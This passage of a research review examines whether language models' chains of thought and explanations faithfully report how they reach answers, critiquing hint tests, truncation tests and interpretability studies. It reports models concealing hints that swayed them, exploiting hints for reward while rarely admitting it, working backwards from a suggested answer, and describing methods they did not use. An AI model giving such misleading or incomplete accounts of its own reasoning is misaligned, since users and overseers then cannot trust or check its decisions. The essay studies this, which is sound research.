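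Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, and the differences are small. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to about seven judgements, and chance often produces a gap of that size. The study is therefore weak evidence that arguments for and against an answer help readers' judgement, and no real evidence that chains of thought harm it.

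The best format also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, readers of the one-sided rationale would have been correct about 71% of the time, compared with 66% for readers of arguments for and against. Somebody who accepted every answer without reading anything would have been correct 90% of the time. Arguments against an answer are more useful when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

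The arguments also varied in quality. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the third model still had to write up to 250 words on why the solution might be wrong. It listed possible errors, such as forgetting a factor of a half, without finding any that R1 had made. An attentive reader might take this as a sign that the solution was right, but a less confident one might see only a long list of problems.

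### Preferred explanations and useful ones

Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model had written the rationales after seeing only the problem and R1's answer, so the explanations people most often said had helped were the least connected to how R1 reached its answers.

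When people found a chain of thought helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were accurate. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 35.6% of the answers to be correct, and 66.7% of their judgements were accurate. R1's reasoning may have been harder to follow when it was going wrong, in which case a reader's confusion is a useful warning. A smooth summary or a rationale written afterwards could remove that warning.

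Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch between what people like and what helps them. They showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the texts. People preferred the plans and the smaller problems but were better at finding the errors in plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in sound reasoning, and they trusted these formats highly but were little inclined to check them.

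Bansal and colleagues had seen the same thing with beer reviews. Their best explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy, yet 70% of the people who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that chooses the explanation format its users like best may therefore choose one that makes them worse at catching mistakes.

### Which sentence mattered?

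People also read a chain of thought to find out how the model got to its answer. For that, they need to know which of its sentences influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell. They used a removal test to decide which sentences mattered:

1. Choose a target sentence in a chain of thought.
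2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep everything else.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. If the new sentence has a different meaning, count the target as dependent on the deleted sentence.

They applied this to the answers DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 gave to simple maths problems. Then they gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each. Every question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which mattered according to the test, along with how the target would begin if that one were missing. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody got even half the questions right. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

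One question was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another option, which restated the problem including the sprint length, looks like the obvious choice. When the researchers deleted the correct sentence, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

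The restatement failed the removal test because the model could still get the 60 metres from the problem, which also gives the length of a sprint. A removal test can miss any cause that has a backup, as it would with the loan applicant's default.

When readers say that one sentence depends on another, they probably mean that its content came from the other sentence or is justified by it. The removal test instead shows what led the model to write that sentence at that point. "Let me break this down" can strongly affect what the model writes next without containing any information about sprints.

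Levy and colleagues asked people which sentence, if deleted, would make the AI write something significantly different, rather than asking about dependence in the ordinary sense. People earned a bonus for doing well. The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict this from reading, but weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that they misunderstand how the model reasons, because deleting one sentence at a time reveals only part of that process.

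Other examples are harder to explain. In a problem about the price of drinking glasses, the model finished its calculation and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the beginning, the model went straight to stating the total cost. Those opening words seem unrelated to whether the model checks its work. They may have had a strong influence, or the model may have been so close to either continuation that any small change would have switched it. Because the researchers had the model always choose the most likely next word, the test can't distinguish these possibilities. It also doesn't show whether a deletion would have changed the model's final answer.

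People chose correctly 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek R1 but only 20.9% for Qwen 3, which is worse than guessing. They must have relied on an expectation that was systematically wrong for Qwen 3, perhaps that sentences containing facts matter more than filler.

Changing facts would tell readers more of what they want to know than deleting sentences would. For example, a researcher could change the length of a sprint to 80 metres in the problem, leave it at 60 in the restatement, and see which number the model uses next.

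## Language models' accounts of their own answers

A language model can write out reasoning before it answers or an explanation afterwards. The reasoning, called a chain of thought, may help produce the answer, but the later explanation can't. Many systems now write both. A reasoning model, trained to work through problems at length, writes a long chain of thought and then a final answer, often with a short explanation for the user.

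Lipton's point that one process may decide and another explain applies fully to an explanation written after the answer. The model can reread the question and its answer and write whatever would usually support such an answer, much as the Frogger program did for its moves. The point applies to a chain of thought only if the model had in effect settled on the answer before writing out the reasoning. This is possible because, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reasoning that comes before an answer does not necessarily cause it.

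The complaint about selectivity applies to both texts. Even a chain of thought that produces the answer can leave out something in the question that influenced the answer. Both texts are also fluent prose, which can make people agree with wrong answers as well as right ones. Rudin's worry about right outputs with the wrong reasons applies too, but her argument that a surrogate must sometimes predict the wrong output doesn't, because nobody could use either text in place of the model.

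### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the same fixed number of layers to calculate each one. Some problems need more consecutive steps than those layers allow. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason, explains that writing gets around this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back when it works out what comes next. Researchers have found components that do this, for example by looking back at "Step 4" to write "Step 5".

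Pan and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks, which found that chains of thought brought large gains mainly in maths and symbolic logic. On other tasks they helped much less, and sometimes made performance worse. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to matter in a long calculation than on a question the model can answer at once.

Lanham and colleagues tested this on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought averaged about four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether it gave the same answer as with the full reasoning. In the inserted-error test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

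One question concerned an imaginary population in which 30% of people own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The model was evidently using what it had written, because when the researchers' version changed 24% to 20%, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

The last two columns of this table show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

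| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by truncation | Changed by an inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Completing a text | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Elementary science | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Without reasoning, the model changed more than 60% of its answers to the algebra problems, but less than 10% on each of three sets of science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

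Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. In a separate experiment with sums, models depended less on their reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends less on its written reasoning when it can already answer the question. If so, whether a model's reasoning matters depends on how hard the question is for that model.

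They also tested two other ways the text might help. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the model only needs more tokens, and so more calculation, before it answers. This brought no improvement, though according to Barez and colleagues, later researchers did get improvements from such filler, particularly after training models to use it. They also had another model paraphrase the reasoning, to see whether the original wording contains a code that people can't read. The first model was about as accurate with the paraphrase.

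These tests measure whether an answer depends on the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is faithful. A model might recognise an answer at once and then give its true grounds for it, and Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also point out in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that when a model notices an inserted error and answers correctly, the test counts this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, even though it is what most users would want.

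The test's results can mislead. The answer may stay the same because the model had another sufficient basis for it, just as the loan applicant would have been refused even without her default. Or it may change only because the model was confused by edited text that it would never have written itself. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer version of the test, which corrupts steps at up to five positions and deletes everything after the error. This at least stops the model from correcting the error later in the text.

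### The hint test

The hint test asks whether a model acknowledges something that the experimenter knows to have influenced it. The idea is the same as in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the stockings, and the test has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its text acknowledges the hint.

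The result is usually a rate:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all answers that switched to the hint

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023, on models that are now out of date. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the prompt included example multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

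In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), rewarding a model for correct answers during training raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. Models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

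Reasoning models still seem to be better than others at mentioning the hints. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3, which was not a reasoning model, only 7%.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, which always pointed to wrong answers. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and, by the main measure, acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate, but in two families the newer model acknowledged hints more often than the older one.

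DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in this experiment, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, DeepSeek may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so it is risky to quote it as a fact about the model alone.

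Young's own data show how much the judge matters. The main judge of whether the reasoning depended on the hint was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, then sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
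|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Suppose a model mentions the professor's opinion and then gives what looks like an independent argument for the same answer. The second procedure counts this as an acknowledgement because the opinion is mentioned, but Claude may not, because the argument doesn't seem to rely on it. Both decisions are reasonable, but they measure different things. Young writes that the ranking of the models stays stable whichever judge is used, but Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the second procedure and seventh by Claude's judgement.

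According to Claude, models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules and least open about social pressure. Young suggests that training may have taught them to flag ethical violations but not to admit deferring to someone. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it. If true, it would be unfortunate, because users are much more likely to mention their own or their boss's opinion than a stolen answer key.

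### What the user sees

Young also searched the chains of thought and the final answers for keywords connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such a keyword, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The gap was widest for Step-3.5-Flash, at 97.8% and 3.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, keywords appeared in 93.0% of the chains of thought and in none of the answers. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, at 95.5% and 72.5%.

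Suppose a bank clerk asks a model whether our loan applicant qualifies, and adds that the branch manager would refuse her. If this remark tips the model towards refusal, its chain of thought may well mention the manager, but its final answer is much less likely to. If it does not, the clerk, who sees only the final answer, cannot tell that the model was partly repeating the manager's opinion, and may even show the manager the answer as independent support.

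Young calls the gap suppression, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Keyword searches are crude, as Young acknowledges, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. The prompts also asked only for a choice among four options, so a short answer had little room for anything else. Whatever the cause, someone who sees only the answer gets an explanation written after the reasoning that omits most of the evidence about the hint. High acknowledgement rates in the chains of thought don't help that person, who can't read them.

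A user might try asking the model directly. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, did this with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint without prompting in 20.7% of trials. Among those with full data, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are not comparable with Young's because Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint had no effect. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

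Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and they said yes in 99.4% of the trials. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the models could have found the hints by rereading the conversation, and the question strongly suggested that there was something to find. In another experiment, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported one 68.2% of the time. A model's yes to the follow-up question is therefore another explanation written afterwards, and is weak evidence about what influenced its first answer.

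### Evidence from inside the models

A hint test compares a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also trace which of the model's internal features influence which others when it answers a particular question. Barez and colleagues report two cases of such tracing from Lindsey and colleagues (2025).

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using several processes at once. One worked like a lookup table, treating the sum as something near 36 plus something near 60, while others did the addition itself. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is mathematically correct, but the explanation left out the lookup and described a procedure that the researchers hadn't found in the network. People also tend to explain their choices with commonly accepted theories, and the model was trained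 on human writing, which includes many explanations of how to carry the one.

The model gave this description after it had answered, in reply to a question about its answer. The description is therefore better evidence about explanations written afterwards than about chains of thought, although Barez and colleagues present it as evidence about the latter.

In the other case, the model did write its reasoning before its answer. The prompt gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended at 4, including an intermediate value of 0.8. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer and chosen 0.8 to reach it. A reader would naturally think that the model had calculated 0.8. These are single examples, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

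Cox and colleagues looked for signs of the answer before the reasoning began. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families four kinds of question with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the network's internal values, a long list of numbers x, at the final colon. From 500 training questions, they calculated

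w = average of x when the final answer was yes − average of x when it was no

For a new question, they measured how closely x pointed in the direction of w and used this to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning. The table shows the AUC of these predictions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Lowest AUC of the five models | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993 | 0.998 |
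| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688 | 0.878 |

Prediction was worst for logical deduction, the task on which reasoning improved accuracy most. For example, reasoning raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. This fits the finding by Lanham and colleagues that reasoning matters more when the model can't do the task without it.

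Being able to predict an answer doesn't prove that the model had committed to it. A weather forecaster can predict that people will carry umbrellas before any of them have decided to. So Cox and colleagues intervened, adding a multiple of w to the network's internal values while it wrote:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. This reversed the answer often, and more often than an equally strong push in a random direction at right angles to w. In one case, the model had correctly answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, but after the push it wrote that he was a basketball player and reached the wrong answer from that claim. In other cases it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

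The false statement about Messi is striking because it coherently supported the new answer. But Cox and colleagues continued their intervention while the model wrote its final answer, so the intervention may have directly influenced the choice of the last word. They leave open whether it had changed an earlier commitment to an answer.

Cox and colleagues also found that the reasoning could override the answer a model initially favored. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed the wrong way, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. The models could reach an answer without the reasoning, but it still influenced them, so they may be better described as inclined toward an initial answer than committed to it. These results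 may not extend to current systems. With the one reasoning model they tried, Cox and colleagues had some success in predicting the answer but little in changing it.

Sometimes researchers know for certain that the answer came first. Developers who have answers but no worked solutions may show a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write the reasoning in between, which they then use to train another model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer steers such text. Let H be the model's uncertainty about the next token, Q the question, A the answer and R the reasoning so far. Their measure is the average over all tokens of

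H(next token, given Q and R) − H(next token, given Q, A and R)

The measure is large if seeing the answer makes the model much surer of what to write. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words that the reasoning shared with the answer, but it *increased* the measure. Peng and colleagues think this is because a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. A person checking for suspicious wording would have thought that the instruction had worked. It did help to have the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fill it in.

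### Cases without a planted hint

Most of these experiments use an artificial hint or interfere with the model, so they may exaggerate the problem in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided both in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 leading models, in separate conversations, pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

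Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. The same reasoning should have led it to answer yes to the reversed question. Instead, it reasoned that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% of the time to the second.

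Models make random mistakes too, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as a failure only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on questions of that type in general, and this leaning had to give the wrong answer to the question it did worse on. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini failed 13.49%, DeepSeek-R1 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning 0.04%, or two pairs.

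The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, which could lead to contradictory answers without any rationalisation. This explanation remains possible for about half of the failed pairs, in which the facts changed but the style of argument didn't. But in a median of 18% of the failed pairs, the model used the same facts and argued differently, as it did about the salt flat. Ambiguous questions could also have inflated the rates, which were between 3.2% and 19.6% in earlier versions of the study and fell after the researchers removed more of these questions.

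The low rates for the better models are encouraging, but the test detects only one kind of hidden influence, a general tendency to answer yes or no. It can't detect a bias that affects both questions in a pair consistently.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asked for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then gave the correct answer, n = 1, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n, although the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labelled the step invalid, so it could detect the fault, though it may not have done so while writing. Reasoning models took such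 shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its reasoning and silently corrects it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. The model calculates the longest side as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to add up the perimeter. The 13 can't have come from the written calculation. An attentive reader can at least notice that the two numbers disagree, whereas the explanation about carrying the one gave readers no sign of a problem, because it was consistent and the sum was right.

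*Would this change your answer?* (2026) presents a method for finding a wider variety of cases by running counterfactual experiments on a model's behaviour, not limited to one planted hint. In some cases the chain of thought gives a wrong cause, while in others it only omits important parts of the decision, so that a reader couldn't have predicted what the model would do. Whether such omissions make it unfaithful or merely incomplete is a separate question.

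### How much researchers rely on this text

Barez and colleagues wanted to know how often researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chains of thought in the abstract, dated between April 2024 and June 2025. GPT-4o then read excerpts from each and sorted the papers into five levels:

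| Use of the chain of thought | Papers |
|---|---|
| No claim that it explains the model, or only a passing remark | 631 |
| Shown to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it | 152 |
| A method depends on it, for example to diagnose the model's errors | 186 |
| A claim about safety or readiness for use depends on it | 31 |

(The top row combines two levels.) Barez and colleagues add the last two rows and conclude that 217 papers, or 21.7%, make claims that would fail if the chains of thought were unfaithful.

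The count of 217 papers in the last two rows is probably too high. In one of the researchers' checks, a person classified 100 random papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had put 10 of them in the last two rows when the person hadn't. Most of these 10 used chains of thought as part of a method, for instance in training, but never claimed that the chains explained the model. A paper that uses reasoning text to train a better model can succeed even if the text is unfaithful. If GPT-4o made the same error at the same rate across all 1,000 papers, about 100 of the 217 don't belong in those rows. That leaves about 12% of the papers, plus any that GPT-4o missed.

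The share was higher in some fields where mistakes can be serious: 14 of 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, but 3 of 13 in law and finance. Barez and colleagues checked these fields more carefully, but the numbers are small. They describe medical systems that go through a patient's scan step by step and cite clinical guidelines before giving a diagnosis. The developers present these systems as more transparent for that reason. A doctor can check the stated reasoning against the scan and the guidelines, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on that reasoning.

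## When a rationale omits a cause: incomplete or unfaithful?

Suppose that a bank now uses a language model to apply the loan rule:

approve if (steady income OR collateral) AND no recent default

An applicant has a steady income and a default from two years ago, and the rule doesn't define "recent". When a clerk asks about her, the model writes that two years is a long time and recommends approval. When the clerk adds that the branch manager would refuse her, the model writes that the default is still recent and recommends refusal, without mentioning the manager.

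The remark changed the answer and the text leaves it out, but people can still disagree about what the omission proves. Some would call the text unfaithful, because it suggests that the rule settled the matter when the manager's opinion did. Others would call it incomplete, because the model may really have refused her for having a recent default, which the text correctly reports. People also leave out most causes when they explain things, so omitting one cause isn't enough to make an explanation false.

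### Four conditions for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if it meets four conditions:

- *Causal relevance*: each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion depends on the reasoning. Suppose that a prompt asks for the perimeter of a triangle and includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model correctly works out all three sides and then copies 32 from the prompt, its reasoning is not what produced the answer.
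- *Completeness*: the text discloses every critical cause.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

The text about the applicant could meet most of these. If changing "still recent" to "no longer recent" leads the model to approve her, the step is relevant and the conclusion depends on it. The argument is also logically valid, but the text is incomplete.

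Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required for faithfulness, because a model can itself reason badly, but they go on to call all four of their conditions jointly necessary. Their first claim is correct, since an accurate report of a model's reasoning has to include any bad inferences the model made.

Barez and colleagues accept idealisation, so a complete text needs to report only the causally important factors and how they relate, not every computation. The text about the applicant is still incomplete by this standard, because it omits the manager's remark, which reversed the recommendation and was therefore important. Hint tests only consider answers that switched to the hint, so every text that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete for the same reason.

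They also set out what a reader can still conclude from a text that fails:

| Failure | Conditions it violates | How to detect it | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text rationalises an answer that came from a bias or hint | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Change the prompt and run the model again | The text is actively misleading about how the model decided |
| The model makes an error and silently corrects it | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Read the text closely | The answer is correct, but the stated route to it may be wrong |
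| The model uses a shortcut that the text doesn't mention | Completeness | Look inside the model | The text is "lossy, not false", and useful once someone has validated it |

This is more helpful than a single verdict of "unfaithful", but two of the rows are questionable. One example of an unmentioned shortcut is the sum 36 + 59, where the model said it had carried the one. Researchers didn't find that procedure in the network, so the description seems false, not just incomplete. Critics of the hint test reject the top row's assumption that if a text omits a hint, the answer didn't depend on the text.

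### The argument that silence is compression

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) wrote *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* in response to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), the first version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that a language model computes many things at once, so a step-by-step text has to compress the computation and leave things out. In their view, the hint test is useful for showing whether a model reports one particular influence, but a text can omit the hint and still match the rest of the computation.

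Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares that marked an option as correct. As in earlier studies, most of the rationales for switched answers (about 80% or more) didn't acknowledge the hint. They then applied two other measures to the rationales that left it out.

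One measure replaces the whole text with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other adjusts the model's weights until it has "unlearned" one step of the reasoning, then asks for an answer with no written reasoning. If unlearning any single step changes the answer, the whole text counts as faithful. For the professor hint, the results over three sets of questions add up as follows:

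| Model | Silent texts that pass the dots test | Silent texts that pass the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89 of 280 (32%) | 133 of 173 (77%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 565 of 1,497 (38%) | 264 of 985 (27%) |

Many texts that fail the hint test therefore pass another test. The text about the loan applicant would also pass the dots test if the model approved her without it. That would show that the text helped produce the refusal, even though it doesn't mention the manager. The dots test checks whether the decision depends on the text, and the hint test checks whether the text is complete, so a text can pass one and fail the other without either test being flawed.

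The unlearning test is lenient because a text passes if just one step succeeds, so a longer text has more chances to pass. The test also applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which means the model didn't need the text to reach that answer.

The dots test sometimes gave strong evidence that the answers did not depend on the texts. When Zaman and Srivastava gave the metadata hint to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, replacing the text with dots changed only 1 of 659 answers.

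### Sampling until a text mentions the hint

If a model leaves out a hint because it is compressing, Zaman and Srivastava reason, it may mention the hint on another attempt. If the model is genuinely unfaithful, more attempts shouldn't help. They sampled 128 texts for each question and kept the n texts whose answers switched to the hint. If c of those acknowledge the hint, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement among k of them is

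faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all k texts are silent.

Suppose 2 of 10 texts mention the hint. For a single text, the formula gives 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. Of the 210 possible selections of four texts, 70 contain only texts that omit the hint, so faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210 = 0.67. For nine texts, faithful@9 is 1, because only eight texts omit the hint.

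The model behaves the same way in all three cases. As long as some texts mention the hint and others don't, faithful@k has to rise with k until it reaches 1, so the rise doesn't show why the other texts omit the hint. A user usually sees one text, so the relevant figure for her is 0.20.

Zaman and Srivastava anticipate the objection that they are selecting favourable runs, and answer it by comparing hints. Gemma's score was close to 0.9 at k = 16 with the professor hint, but the small models' scores barely rose with the other two hints. They argue that if models were faithful only by chance, the curves for all the hints would grow similarly and differ at most in their base rates.

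But different base rates are enough to produce this contrast. If each text has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor and a 0.1% chance of mentioning the metadata, at least one of 16 texts will mention the professor 89% of the time and the metadata only 1.6% of the time. Chance alone would then produce a steep curve for the professor and one that looks flat for the metadata.

The steep curve may also be partly due to mistakes by the judge, a language model that decided whether each text acknowledged the hint. When checked against 100 texts the researchers had labelled, it wrongly found an acknowledgement in about 11% of the texts that had none. If these mistakes were independent, they alone would raise faithful@16 to about 0.84 for a model that never acknowledged the hint. The flat curves show that the judge can't have been this unreliable for every hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the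 dots and unlearning tests on texts without any words from the hint and got similar results, but they don't report doing the same for the sampling experiment.

Even the direction of the contrast can depend on the judge. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined more closely the two procedures that had ranked the professor and metadata hints in opposite orders. In 883 texts, the phrase search and panel detected an acknowledgement of the professor but Claude did not. The reverse happened in only 2 texts.

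The flat curves are also awkward for Zaman and Srivastava's own position because, by their reasoning, such curves indicate genuine unfaithfulness. On one set of science questions, the metadata hint, which influenced the model most, switched 2,282 of Gemma's 2,376 answers, and the judge found an acknowledgement in only 10 of those cases.

### How a hint can act through a silent text

Zaman and Srivastava's best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a direct part and a part that passes through something in between. Let x be the prompt without the hint and xₕ the prompt with it. Let c be the text that the model writes without the hint, and cₕ the text that it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, given a prompt and a text, then

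direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Some invented probabilities show how this works for the loan applicant:

| Prompt | Reasoning in the text | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Without the manager's remark | Two years is a long time | 0.10 |
| With the remark | Two years is a long time | 0.25 |
| Without the remark | Two years is still recent | 0.80 |

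The direct effect of the remark is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.70. Most of the manager's influence comes through the text, even though the text doesn't mention him.

With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was usually the larger of the two for the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. With Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the text made the hinted answer less likely.

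These results complicate a common reading of the early hint experiments, because a bias can change a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. The manager's remark did this by changing the argument. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes Turpin and colleagues as rejecting the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. On this reading, the bias changed the answers but left the reasoning roughly the same, because none of it mentioned the bias.

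Zaman and Srivastava conclude that explanations that don't mention a hint aren't purely post-hoc. They are right that such an explanation can help produce the answer, but it can still be slanted. In one of their examples, the hint led a model to treat an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear of obstacles. In another, the model skipped options that it had considered when there was no hint. They also found traces of words from the hint inside the network while it wrote, often at the start of a numbered step, and suggest that the hint may shape the explanation to fit the hinted answer. Since some of the explanations state an answer, pasting them into a prompt without the hint could make that answer more likely even if the reasoning is poor.

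In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. This doesn't address the objection that many of these texts may not be unfaithful. A better reply, based on their own conditions, is that a text that passes on a hint's influence without disclosing it can meet the condition of dependence and still fail completeness.

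But that reply would create a problem for their table. The text about the applicant fails only completeness, so it belongs in the bottom row with texts that are "lossy, not false". Yet a clerk who reads it will believe that the rule required a refusal. The lender's letter had the same problem. It mentioned only one of two sufficient reasons, and the applicant drew the wrong conclusion even though every word was true.

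### Why the measures don't settle it

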